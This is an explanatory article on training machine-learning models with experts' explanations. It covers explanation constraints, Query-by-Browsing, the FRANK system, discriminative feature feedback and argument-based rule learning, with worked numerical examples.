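# Training machine-learning models on experts' explanations of their decisions

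## What an expert's explanation adds to a training label

Explanation-guided learning is a branch of machine learning in which the people who supply the correct answers also supply their reasons. A radiologist who labels a scan as cancerous can outline the lesion, and a recruiter who shortlists an applicant can cite the applicant's doctorate as the reason. The learning algorithm then looks for a model that reaches the same answers for the same reasons. *Going Beyond XAI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), lists several other names for it, including explanation supervision and learning from explanation.

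### Many rules for one set of labels

Ordinary supervised learning starts from a collection of cases. Each case has features, such as a patient's age and temperature or the pixels of an image, and a label, which is the right answer for that case. A model is a rule that takes in the features and returns an answer. Before training, the designer chooses a family of candidate models, called the hypothesis class, and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong a model's answers are. The simplest loss counts mistakes. Training is a search through the hypothesis class for a model with a low loss on the labelled cases, in the hope that it will also do well on new ones.

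Training on labels alone does not take reasons into account. The loss compares answers with labels, so two models that give the same answers have the same loss, even if they reach those answers differently. A decision model is the set of features and rules that a person or a trained model uses to get from a case to a verdict. Many decision models can fit the same set of labels. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Kurosawa film whose characters give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Rudin (2025) reports in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the effect occurs across a wide variety of datasets.

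Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records from Catalan prisons to measure how much similarly accurate models differ. Their candidate models are scoring sheets that give each item in a prisoner's file a whole number of points and predict a return to prison if the total is above a threshold. An optimisation program found 78 sheets with nearly the same accuracy, though the points for particular items varied widely. Two sheets drawn at random agreed on 91% of the people released in 2019, and nearly 70% of those people received the same prediction from all 78. That is fairly reassuring for a prisoner worried about arbitrary treatment, but because sheets with such different points agreed so often, agreement on predictions is weak evidence of a model's grounds.

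Rudin attributes the effect to noise in the outcomes, and expects less of it where the input determines the label, as with a photograph of a chair. But more than one rule can fit the labels even without noise. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) generated tiny coloured images in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels shared a colour and the three top-middle pixels all differed; in the other, neither condition held. Either condition was enough to classify every image correctly, so the labels favoured neither rule, yet their network learned the corner rule every time they retrained it from a new random start.

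### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) A less accurate program, which learned readable if-then rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

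The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. But asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous without prompt treatment, so a model that scored these patients as low risk could have led hospitals to send home people whose survival depended on admission. High accuracy on held-out test patients did not reveal this danger, because those patients had received the same care.

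Asthma was a confound here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that will not hold when the model is used. Whether a feature is a confound therefore depends on what the model is used for. Caruana points out that an insurer should use the asthma pattern to forecast deaths under existing care, but a hospital should not use it to decide whom to admit.

The project gave up the neural networks because they had surely learned the asthma pattern that the rule program found, and nobody could tell what else they had picked up. Logistic regression had learned the pattern too, but a person could change its weight on asthma from negative to positive. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible model that people could still read to 14,199 of the patients, each with 46 features. The model adds up separate curves for single features and a few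 pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It again gave patients with asthma a lower predicted risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspect has the same cause. They could correct such an effect by deleting its curve or redrawing it by hand.

That repair happens after training, and it requires a model in which a person can find and change the relevant part. A deep network has no separate curve for asthma that a doctor could correct. An explanation used as training input supplies the same knowledge during training. A doctor states that asthma raises the risk, and the training process favours models consistent with that statement.

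### Ways of stating a reason

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) defines an explanation as any answer a person might give to the question "Why does data point x have label y?". An explanation given to the model during training is a user explanation. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) lists many of its forms. The table adds marked passages and regions, which are common in work on text and medical images.

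| Form | Example | What the learner still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Named feature | The salary column mattered for this row | Which values count, and in which direction |
| Rule | Salary greater than 10,000 | How far the rule extends beyond this case |
| Importance weights | White blood cell count 0.8, fever 0.4, patient history 0.2 | Which quantity inside the model should equal 0.8 |
| Marked passage or region | A lesion outlined on a CT scan | What it is about the marked part that matters |
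| Intermediate concept | "Irregular heart rhythm" | How to detect the concept in the raw trace |
| Free text | A teacher's remark that one answer has better vocabulary for the class | Which features or concepts the words refer to |

A marked stretch of text is usually called a rationale. A concept, as used in the fifth row, is a named property that lies between the raw input and the verdict.

Users' explanations can also be local, concerning one case, or global, meant to hold for all cases. People mostly give local ones, which can look inconsistent. Dix and colleagues imagine a selection panel that prefers one candidate "because they have a PhD and high publication rate" and another for industrial experience and grant income. Listeners understand each reason as applying to similar candidates, but the two would conflict if a learning program treated them as global rules. Some local explanations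 compare cases, for example by saying that one patient differs from another because a certain reading is much higher. Such a comparison leaves out everything the two patients share, including features that may have been essential to both diagnoses.

### A worked example with two features

A recruiter sorts six applicants for an academic post. Let $x_1$ be 1 if an applicant has a doctorate and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the applicant has a long publication list and 0 otherwise. The recruiter accepts the three applicants who have both and rejects the three who have neither. Each possible model computes a score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and accepts anyone who scores 0.7 or more.

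| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Rule in words | Correct on the six | Doctorate, short list | No doctorate, long list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Doctorate | 6 | Accept | Reject |
| (0, 1) | Publications | 6 | Reject | Accept |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Both required | 6 | Reject | Reject |

All of these models match the recruiter's verdicts, and a thousand more applicants of the same two types would not help us choose between them. If the recruiter explains that only the doctorate counted, only the first row fits that explanation.

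A developer can impose the explanation as a hard or a soft constraint. A hard constraint rules out every model that breaks it, which here means fixing $w_2 = 0$. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss, say $\lambda w_2^2$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly violations are penalized. If the loss is the squared gap between the score and the verdict (1 for accept, 0 for reject), the six applicants contribute $3(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$, which is zero for every pair of weights that sums to 1. Adding the penalty with any positive $\lambda$ leaves $(1, 0)$ as the only minimum. The explanation does not reduce accuracy, because it only chooses among models that fit the labels equally well.

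The recruiter rejects a seventh applicant, who has a doctorate and a short publication list. The verdicts now conflict with the recruiter's stated reason. Minimizing squared error alone gives weights of (0, 1). The hard constraint gives (0.75, 0), a model that still relies on the doctorate and wrongly accepts the seventh applicant. The soft constraint with $\lambda = 1$ gives weights of 3/7 each. That model gets all seven verdicts right, but half of its weight is on a feature that the recruiter claims to ignore.

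"Learning to decide like the recruiter" could mean several things. One target is the recruiter's verdicts, which the publications rule and the "both required" rule reproduce in all seven cases. Another is the stated policy, the weights and rules that the recruiter reports using. Only the doctorate rule follows it, and that rule gets one case wrong. A third is the policy inferred statistically from the decisions. A least-squares fit to the seven decisions puts all the weight on publications, the opposite of what the recruiter reported. (With only the first six applicants, no such fit could have separated the two features, because they never varied independently.) The recruiter may have misdescribed a habit, or the seventh rejection may have been a slip or depended on something outside the two features. Seven decisions are too few to tell, and finding out how often experts' reports match their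 decisions requires experiments on experts.

### Constraints on models without readable weights

The two weights in the example are the model's reasons, and anyone can read them directly. A deep network has millions of weights, none of which stands for "doctorate", so constraining its reasons requires a procedure for extracting them. The procedure usually produces an attribution, which is a score for how much each input feature contributed to the answer. For an image, a heatmap displays the scores.

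Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, give a definition that covers both situations. An explanation is a function $g(h, x)$ that takes a model $h$ and a case $x$ and returns a list of numbers. The expert supplies a set $C(x)$ of acceptable values, and the model satisfies the explanation constraint if $g(h, x)$ lies in $C(x)$ for every $x$. For the recruiter, $g$ returns the two weights and $C(x)$ contains every pair whose second entry is zero. In practice an expert explains only $k$ cases, which don't need labels. Training minimises the loss on the $n$ labelled cases while keeping the average violation on the explained cases below a tolerance $\tau$.

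From this Pukdee and colleagues derive a guarantee about a trained model's error on new cases. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathrm{err}(h) \le \mathrm{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}) + 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_{\tau+\varepsilon_k}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_{\tau+\varepsilon_k}$ is the set of models that roughly satisfy the constraint, and $R_n$ measures how well that set could fit $n$ random labels, so it falls as the set gets smaller. The term $\varepsilon_k$ allows for the expert having explained only a sample. A good explanation shrinks the set, so fewer labels are needed to choose a model from it. The first term is the error of the best model in the set. If the expert's reasons are wrong or the tolerance is too tight, the constraint may exclude every good model, and more labels will not reduce this error.

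Soft constraints are partly a response to the problem that human annotations may be imprecise. For this reason, Ross and colleagues penalise a network's sensitivity to features that an expert has marked as irrelevant, rather than removing those features outright. Gao and colleagues give an example of such imprecision, a coarsely drawn outline that cuts off part of the object.

A further risk comes from $g$ itself. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if it agrees with what a person would have said. Training can make explanations more plausible without changing the model's decisions much. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested for this with pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. The researchers planted a shortcut in the training images, such as a coloured corner patch that correlated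 with the type of garment, and used the garment's outline as the expert's reason. Penalties on attributions raised a measure of agreement with the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images with the shortcut scrambled rose by at most 1.6 points on average, and even this may overstate the gain, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on those same images. Methods that used the outlines to alter the training pictures, for instance by showing the garment alone, gained up to 4.8 points.

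Hase and Bansal describe a related result for language. Several groups had trained models to generate written explanations as an additional output, and none found that the models became better at the task itself. In both settings, training made the models' explanations more like people's but improved their answers little or not at all.

### Expert systems and explanation-based learning

People were trying to put experts' reasons into machines before most of these methods existed. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on if-then rules that engineers wrote down after long interviews with specialists, a slow process called knowledge elicitation. Specialists who judged cases easily often could not state the rules they were following, and the rules they did state had exceptions that emerged only with new cases. Engineers called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Learning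 from labelled examples offered a way around it because specialists only had to give verdicts, but the labels did not record their reasons. Dix and colleagues count knowledge elicitation among the forerunners of user explanation.

Explanation-based learning, a method from the 1980s, drew its explanations from a formal theory of the subject, called the domain theory. The program took a single example, used the theory to prove that the example belonged to its class, and kept only the features used in the proof. In chess, the domain theory is the rules of the game. If Black must lose the queen within two moves, the proof involves the pieces that trap the queen but not pawns elsewhere on the board, so the program can learn a rule from one position that applies to many. In practice, checking the learned rules takes longer as they accumulate, a problem Steven Minton analysed in 1990. The method's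 larger limitation was that it needed a very strong domain theory, which exists for chess but not for pneumonia.

Like the proof, a user's explanation identifies the features that matter in a given case, but the user picks them out by hand instead of deducing them, and the explanation may be wrong. Each of the eight methods below combines one form of explanation, ranging from a marked table cell to a sentence of free text, with one way of making a model follow it.

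## Query-by-Browsing: marking the columns and cells that mattered

Query-by-Browsing is a program that lets users search a database without writing a query. The user scrolls through a table, ticks some rows that belong in the result and crosses some that do not, and the program infers a rule that separates the ticks from the crosses. The computer scientist Alan Dix proposed it in 1992 to show how learning programs could pick up social, gender and ethnic bias, and how displaying their rules could expose it. *Query by Browsing* (Dix and Patrick, 1994) described the first working version. Since March 2025, users have also been able to mark the columns and cells that influenced their choices.

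The inferred rule is a decision tree. Each row starts at the root and passes through yes/no tests until it reaches a leaf, which classifies it as wanted or unwanted. A test can compare a column with a constant (balance > −100) or with another column (balance < overdraft limit). The program translates the tree into SQL, the standard language for database queries, then displays the query and highlights the rows it selects. The query shows whether the rule requires a salary above 15,000 or above 15,500, which the highlighting can't reveal if nobody on the screen earns an amount in between. The highlighted rows help users understand a query that contains a confusing "and not".

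Dix and Patrick's example shows why users might want to give reasons. A bank employee ticks the two of six customers who are at least 100 pounds overdrawn and past their agreed limit. They are also the only two with the title "Mr", so the learner finds that "title = Mr" fits every tick and cross. With so few examples, many rules will fit, and the problem gets worse further down the tree, where a test may have only one or two rows of each kind to separate. Dix and Patrick suggested biasing the learner towards plausible columns, such as monetary ones in a bank. They wanted this to be "a bias rather than a prohibition", because a bank might have a legitimate use for a personal attribute.

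### How the learner chooses a test

The program uses a variant of ID3, Ross Quinlan's algorithm for building a decision tree from the top down. At each node, ID3 scores every available test on the rows that reach that node and keeps the test with the highest score. It repeats this in each branch until all the rows there have the same label. Standard ID3 uses information gain as the score. Dix and Patrick say only that theirs is based on entropy.

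Entropy measures how mixed a group is. If a share $p$ of the rows is wanted, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 1 for an even mixture and 0 if all the rows have the same label. The information gain of a test is the entropy of the group before the split minus the size-weighted average entropy of the two groups after it.

Suppose a user has marked these eight employees (an invented example):

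| Forename | Department | Wage | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Sales | 31,000 | Wanted |
| Tom | Accounts | 28,000 | Wanted |
| Tom | Sales | 35,000 | Wanted |
| Tom | Accounts | 27,000 | Wanted |
| Ann | Cleaning | 29,000 | Unwanted |
| Raj | Sales | 14,000 | Unwanted |
| Eve | Accounts | 12,000 | Unwanted |
| Ben | Cleaning | 16,000 | Unwanted |

Half the rows are wanted, so the entropy at the root is 1 bit. The test "forename = Tom" separates the wanted rows from the unwanted ones completely, so its gain is 1.000. The test "wage > 20,000" puts four wanted rows and one unwanted row in one group, and three unwanted rows in the other. The first group has an entropy of 0.722 and the second has an entropy of 0, so the gain is $1 - \tfrac{5}{8}(0.722) = 0.549$. ID3 chooses the name test and stops. The resulting query returns everyone called Tom, which is unlikely to be what the user intended.

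### What the marks change

*Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) describes two kinds of mark. Clicking a column heading sets the whole column to "important", "ignore" or standard, which gives the learner a global explanation. Clicking a cell sets that cell to "important", "not important" or standard, which gives a local explanation of one choice. The learner drops ignored columns and multiplies the score of any test on an important column by a fixed factor, whose value Dix does not give.

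In the example, when a user marks the wage column as important, the score of the wage test rises to $0.549w$, where $w$ is the factor. The wage test beats the name test if $w$ is greater than $1/0.549$, or about 1.82. With a factor of 2 it scores 1.098, and the learner splits on wage first. This makes the tree longer, because the group of well-paid employees still contains Ann and needs another test. The tests "department = Cleaning" and "forename = Tom" would separate her from the others equally well. Marking the wage column doesn't affect the choice between them, so the learner may still use the name at the next level of the tree.

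Cell marks can settle a choice like this. Their effect depends on the proportion of marked cells among the rows below the current node. Dix gives no equation for this, but a simple illustration is to multiply a column's score by

$$1 + (w-1)q,$$

where $q$ is the share of rows at the node whose cell in that column has an "important" mark. Suppose the user marks the word "Cleaning" in Ann's row, and $w$ is again 2. At the root, one row in eight has the mark, so the multiplier is 1.125. The best department test there rises from 0.311 to 0.350, still far too low to be chosen. At the node with five well-paid employees, one row in five has the mark and the multiplier is 1.2. The department test now scores 0.866 against 0.722 for the name, and the query becomes "wage > 20,000 and department is not Cleaning".

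This arrangement suits local explanations, because a reason given for one employee has little influence on the tests that sort everyone and more on the tests that sort similar employees. But a local reason can't correct a bad test at the root of the tree. If the user had marked only Ann's cell and not the wage column, the learner would still have chosen the name test first and would never have reached a node where the cell mark counted.

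A "not important" mark on a cell lowers its column's score in a similar way, without forbidding the column. In one of Dix's screenshots, marking a single cell containing "Tom" as unimportant removed the name from the query. Dix warns, however, that the algorithm may not always be able to follow such preferences.

Only "ignore" is a hard constraint. The other marks are soft, and they affect the search for a tree rather than the finished tree. In the previous section's recruiter example, the penalty measured how far a model departed from the stated reason. Query-by-Browsing doesn't measure this, so users have to read the query to check whether it is consistent with their marks, which is practical when the tree has two or three tests.

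In *Query-by-Browsing*, the documentation for the current version, Dix calls the support for user explanations limited and mainly a proof of concept. No tests with users appear to have been published, so it is unknown whether marking cells helps people reach the right query with fewer ticks and crosses, or whether they mark the columns they actually used to decide.

### Proposals for trees and importance weights

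The paper that accompanied the 2025 release goes well beyond what Dix built. Dix and colleagues would let a user attach a direction ("salary is large") or an exact rule to a cell. For a vague reason like "large", the learner would have to find the threshold itself. They also want a stronger guarantee than a higher score. If the user explains row $X$ by criterion $A$, a test of $A$ should appear somewhere above the leaf that classifies $X$. (The equivalent for an if-then rule is that $A$ must be among its conditions, which is the starting point of argument-based rule learning.)

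A crude way to guarantee this is to make $A$ the test at the root. But then every row is tested on a reason the user gave for only one of them, and the method fails when the user gives different reasons for several rows. Dix and colleagues therefore suggest modifying the tree from the bottom up. The learner builds a tree as usual and finds the leaf that contains $X$. It then moves up to the nearest node where some rows satisfy $A$ and others don't, inserts a test of $A$ just above that node, and rebuilds everything below.

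Suppose the user gives a wage over 20,000 as the reason for choosing the first Tom in the employee table. The original tree has only the name test. All four rows in Tom's leaf satisfy the wage criterion, so the learner moves up to the root, where five rows satisfy it and three do not. It inserts the wage test there and rebuilds the rest of the tree. The new tree has the same first split as the one built with the weighted score, but this method does not need a large enough multiplier to produce it. In a bigger tree, the learner would often insert the test lower down and leave the other branches unchanged.

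The paper also proposes graded importance, where a doctor could set each symptom's weight by moving sliders or dragging the bars of a chart. For gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, the authors would multiply each split's score by the user's weight for that feature. For neural networks, they would pass the importance values through the network alongside its ordinary signals and use them to adjust the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network's weights. Both methods make the model more likely to rely on a feature, but neither measures the feature's final contribution or ensures that it matches the weight the doctor chose.

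The same feature may have contradictory weights in different cases. Averaging them could produce a compromise that describes nobody's reasoning. Dix and colleagues suggest grouping cases with similar patterns of importance and letting the model learn several ways of reaching the same verdict. The model would then learn two patterns for the selection panel in the previous section, rather than one average. They would also give more weight to explanations from people with more expertise.

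Of these features, the 2025 release includes only the column and cell marks. The directions and rules, the guaranteed tests, the rebuilding from below, the sliders and the grouping of conflicting cases are proposals, and the paper reports no experiments on them.

### Contrastive reasons and the FRANK system

To collect reasons that compare two cases ("$X$ differs from $Y$ because $A$ is larger"), Dix and colleagues would extend an existing program called FRANK, which questions a user's labels. Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia (2025), in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, describe how it works. A user labels records one at a time while a decision tree trains on the labels so far and makes its own prediction for each new record. If the two disagree, FRANK computes a scepticism score:

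$$c(\text{model's label})\,a_{\text{model}} - c(\text{user's label})\,a_{\text{user}}.$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence in a label, and $a$ is the share of times that the model's or the user's past choice of that label became the final decision. Suppose the model gives "reject" a confidence of 0.7 and "hire" 0.3, and that 80% of the model's past "reject" choices and 90% of the user's past "hire" choices became final. The score is $0.56 - 0.27 = 0.29$, which is above the experiments' threshold of 0.05, so FRANK proposes "reject". The user's $a$ starts at 1 and the model's at 0, which prevents challenges before the model has learned anything.

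On request, FRANK justifies its proposal by showing the rule that the tree followed, or similar records that the model gives the same label or a different one. The user can overrule the proposal. FRANK has three other checks that do not depend on scepticism. A supervisor's rules override the user's label. If two people differ at most in a protected attribute such as sex, the user must give them the same label. FRANK also regularly invites the user to relabel past records that contribute to a gap between groups.

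Mazzoni and colleagues tested FRANK only on simulated users, who labelled 2,000 records from each of three datasets. On a dataset about promotions, a simulated user who was right 75% of the time and accepted suggestions at random ended with 86% of decisions correct, compared with 82% under ordinary sceptical learning, which has the challenges but not the other checks. A user who tossed a coin reached 82% with FRANK. These gains are less impressive because 92% of the employees in that dataset have the same label, so a model can raise a careless user's accuracy just by favouring that label. On a dataset about reoffending, a user who always knew the correct label dropped to 66% of decisions correct by accepting suggestions at random and complying with the fairness checks.

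Explanations led some simulated users to accept more suggestions without making them more accurate. On the reoffending data, a user simulated by a simple statistical classifier accepted 94% of suggestions after comparing FRANK's examples with its own judgements, compared with about 50% when it accepted at random. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, though its decisions differed less between men and women.

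In FRANK, only the program gives explanations. Dix and colleagues propose an exchange in which the user gives reasons too. When the program shows a similar past case with a different label, the user would point to a property that separates the two. The program could then look for another past case in which that property does not account for the difference, to prompt a further reason. It would then relearn with the disputed case included, making the properties the user had named part of the decision around that case.

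To learn from such an answer, the program needs information about which cases the answer covers. "A is larger in $X$" might distinguish only these two cases, or it might distinguish every case like $X$ from every case like $Y$.

### Learning from discriminative feature feedback

In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) define contrastive reasons exactly and prove how much they help. The learner receives one case at a time, predicts its label, and cites an earlier case with that label as its explanation. The teacher gives feedback only when the prediction is wrong, supplying the correct label and one feature that is true of the new case and false of the cited one. In the paper's example, the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse, and the teacher corrects this to "fish", with "lives in water" as the distinguishing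 feature.

The theory assumes that the cases fall into $m$ groups, such as land mammals, marine mammals and bony fish, and that every member of a group has the same label. For any two groups with different labels, a single feature must be true of every member of one and false of every member of the other. The feature need not separate all cases with one label from all cases with the other, so living in water can separate bony fish from land mammals even though whales live in water too. When the teacher compares two cases, the feature the teacher gives must separate their whole groups. The learner knows neither the groups nor how many features exist.

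Any decision tree with yes/no tests fits this description. Each leaf is a group, and the feature that separates two leaves is the test where their paths split. The tree from the table of employees has three groups: low-paid staff, well-paid cleaners and other well-paid staff. If the learner wrongly selects Ann because she resembles Tom, who works in Sales, the user can answer that she works in Cleaning.

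The algorithm keeps a list of rules, each tied to a case it has seen. A rule predicts that case's label for any new case that meets all its conditions. When a rule predicts the wrong label, the algorithm adds a condition to it that excludes the feature the teacher named. For example, the rule tied to the Tom in Sales would gain the condition "not in Cleaning". If a new case matches no rule, the algorithm predicts the label of the first case it ever saw, and starts a new rule if that prediction is wrong.

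Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this algorithm makes at most $m^2$ mistakes. The teacher's features separate whole groups, so adding a condition to a rule never excludes any member of the group that the rule stands for. Later members of that group therefore always match the rule, and the algorithm never starts a second rule for the same group, so there are at most $m$ rules. A new rule starts with one condition, and each later mistake involving that rule adds a condition that excludes at least one whole group with a different label. This can happen at most $m-1$ times, so no rule has more than $m$ conditions. Every mistake adds exactly one condition, so there are at most $m \times m$ mistakes.

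For the employee tree, the limit is nine mistakes, however many columns the table has. If the teacher reuses the same $k$ features throughout, the limit is $km$, which is lower when $k$ is less than $m$. A learner given only labels has to find the relevant columns by elimination, and some rules of this kind are computationally intractable to learn that way.

The paper's one experiment used 101 animals with 21 yes/no features and seven labels. In the reported run, the learner made 14 mistakes before its rules classified everything correctly. The teacher was a program that picked at random among the features separating the two animals, so the run is little evidence of how people would perform.

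A NIPS reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) objected, in the published reviews, that the method seems to shift the whole effort of producing the model to the user. The teacher does supply every condition in the final rules, while the learner decides when to ask and assembles the answers. But the teacher gives feedback only after a mistake, which is much less work than writing out the rules in advance, provided the teacher can name a feature that holds for whole groups.

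### When the teacher gives a wrong reason

The original proof assumes that the teacher never errs. The algorithm never removes a condition from a rule, so one wrong feature can make a rule permanently exclude part of its own group. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, first consider treating errors as correct and adding groups to accommodate them, which fails badly because a single error can require many new groups. Suppose every case has the label 0, which takes one group, and then the one case whose $d$ features are all false gets the label 1. No two of the $d$ cases with exactly one true feature can now share a group, because no single feature would separate that group from the exception. The number of groups therefore rises from one to at least $d+1$, and the limit on mistakes now depends on the number of features.

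Their solution is to keep the $m$ groups and allow up to $k$ exceptions, cases where the teacher's label or feature does not fit the groups. The learner adds a condition only after receiving the same feature more times than exceptions could explain, and deletes rules that grow too long. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found that deletion alone gives a better guarantee. A sound rule never needs more than $m-1$ conditions in this version, so an exception must have contributed to any rule with $m$ conditions. Deleting rules when they reach that length limits the learner to $m(m-1) + mk$ mistakes. If every group has its own label, a randomised algorithm makes at most $2m(m-1) + 6k$ mistakes on average.

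The table gives the limits for ten groups, assuming for Dasgupta and Sabato's algorithm that all the exceptions could involve the same misleading feature:

| Exceptions | Dasgupta and Sabato | Sabato | Sabato, one label per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 | 180 |
| 5 | 915 | 140 | 210 |
| 100 | 111,210 | 1,090 | 780 |

These are worst cases over every possible order of examples, and a typical run should do better. But Dasgupta and Sabato prove that no algorithm can improve on the part that grows with $m^2$, even with a perfect teacher.

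Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, drop the assumption about groups and allow any set of possible teachers. In one of their examples, there are infinitely many features, and one of them determines the label. With labels alone, an adversary can choose cases so that the learner is wrong every time. With explanations, the learner can start by predicting 0 for every case, citing a case in which all the features are false. The first time this is wrong, the teacher names the feature that determines the label, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

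Wrong feedback can undo much of this advantage. If the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes with a reliable teacher, then $k$ rounds of wrong feedback raise the limit to $(k+1)d + k$. The learner stays within this limit by starting again whenever it makes more than $d$ mistakes, which can happen only if some feedback was wrong. For certain sets of teachers, no learner can do much better, so each wrong answer leads to nearly $d$ further mistakes. With labels alone, the number of extra mistakes grows much more slowly. The sets that prove this are artificial, because the teacher's answers work like a secret divided into $d$ parts, where fewer than $d$ parts reveal nothing. In the model with $m$ groups, $d$ is of the order of $m^2$, while Sabato's algorithm makes only $m$ extra mistakes for each exception. Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which properties of a problem determine how many mistakes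 a wrong reason causes.

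## Argument-based rule learning: rules that must contain the expert's reasons

In argument-based machine learning, an expert explains a few of the training cases, and the program must find rules that use the expert's reasons to classify those cases correctly. *Argument based machine learning* (Možina, Žabkar and Bratko, 2007) sets out the approach. The expert's reasons are a hard constraint, but only for the cases the expert has explained. Query-by-Browsing, by contrast, only raises the score of a column the user has marked, so its rules may still leave that column out.

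An argument gives a reason for the verdict, as in "Miss White received credit because she has a regular job", or a reason against it, as in "Miss White received credit despite not being rich". A reason can be exact (salary above 5,000) or vague (salary is high). If it is vague, the program finds the threshold. An argument can combine several reasons, and a case can have several arguments.

### CN2 and ABCN2

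The Ljubljana group built the approach into CN2, a rule learner that Peter Clark and Tim Niblett published in 1989. CN2 looks for if-then rules for one class at a time. It starts with a rule that has no conditions and so covers every case, then tries adding each possible condition. It keeps the best few candidates, typically five, and extends each of them in the same way. When the search ends, CN2 stores the best rule it has met, sets aside the cases of that class that the rule covers, and searches again for a rule to cover the rest. The usual score for a rule that covers $n$ cases, $s$ of them in the right class, is

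$$\frac{s+1}{n+2},$$

which favours rules with more cases behind them.

Možina (2009), in the doctoral thesis *Argumentirano strojno učenje* (Slovenian for "argument-based machine learning"), illustrates the method with five applicants for credit:

| Applicant | Credit | Hair | Account | Regular job | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss White | Yes | Blond | Positive | Yes | No |
| Miss Silver | Yes | Blond | Positive | Yes | Yes |
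| Mr Bond | Yes | Blond | Negative | No | Yes |
| Mrs Brown | No | Brown | Negative | Yes | No |
| Mr Grey | No | Grey | Positive | No | No |

CN2 learns the rule that blond applicants get credit, because "hair = blond" has the highest score. It covers all three successful applicants and nobody else, so it scores 4/5, or 0.80. "Rich" scores 0.75, and "regular job" and "positive account" score 0.60 each.

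Now suppose the bank's expert explains that Miss White received credit because she has a regular job. ABCN2, the argument-based version of CN2, deals with explained cases first. For Miss White it starts from the rule "regular job" instead of the empty rule, and adds only conditions that are true of her:

| Rule for giving credit | Approved | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular job | 2 | 1 | 0.60 |
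| Regular job and not rich | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Regular job and positive account | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Regular job and blond hair | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |

ABCN2 can't use the blond-hair rule to explain Miss White, although that rule scores higher than anything in this table. Možina gives the account rule as the sort of result to expect, but on these five cases hair colour works equally well as the second condition. A "despite" argument would exclude hair colour, because ABCN2 discards any candidate rule for an explained case if the rule contains all the reasons in one of that case's "despite" arguments. But the expert would have to claim that blond hair counted against Miss White. ABCN2 has no way to mark a feature as merely irrelevant, as the "ignore" setting in Query-by-Browsing does.

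The account rule also covers Miss Silver, so only Mr Bond still needs a rule. Nobody has explained his case, so ABCN2 uses ordinary CN2, and "rich" and "blond" tie again. The rule that ABCN2 could not use for Miss White may therefore be chosen for Mr Bond, and it would then apply to her as well. Možina's general definition of argument-based learning excludes this because it requires every derivation of an explained verdict to use the expert's reasons, whereas ABCN2 requires only one rule that does. An unemployed blond applicant might still get credit until the expert explains Mr Bond's case too.

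### Scoring rules that the expert helped to write

A program that compares thousands of rules and keeps the best tends to keep one that did well on the training data by chance. Možina generated 300 artificial data sets and searched each for the rule with the highest accuracy. The search always found a rule that was right about every training case it covered, but the true accuracy of these rules ranged from about 50% to 100%.

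Plain CN2 overestimates the quality of all its rules to a similar degree, so the error does little harm. In ABCN2, however, some conditions come from the expert rather than from a search through many candidates, so luck played no part in their selection. Scoring all rules the same way would therefore undervalue those that contain the expert's reasons. Možina's extreme value correction addresses this by estimating how good a rule the search could have found by luck alone.

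The program first shuffles the labels, so that no feature has a real connection with them, and records the score of the best rule it can find. It does this about a hundred times. The score here is the likelihood ratio statistic, which measures how far the mixture of classes among the covered cases departs from the mixture overall. For the best of many random rules, the probability of a score above $x$ is approximately

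$$P = 1 - e^{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}}.$$

The program estimates $\mu$ and $\beta$ from the shuffled data, and $\mu$ rises with the number of rules the search compares. It then finds the score that a single rule, chosen without any search, would exceed with the same probability, and converts that lower score back into an accuracy.

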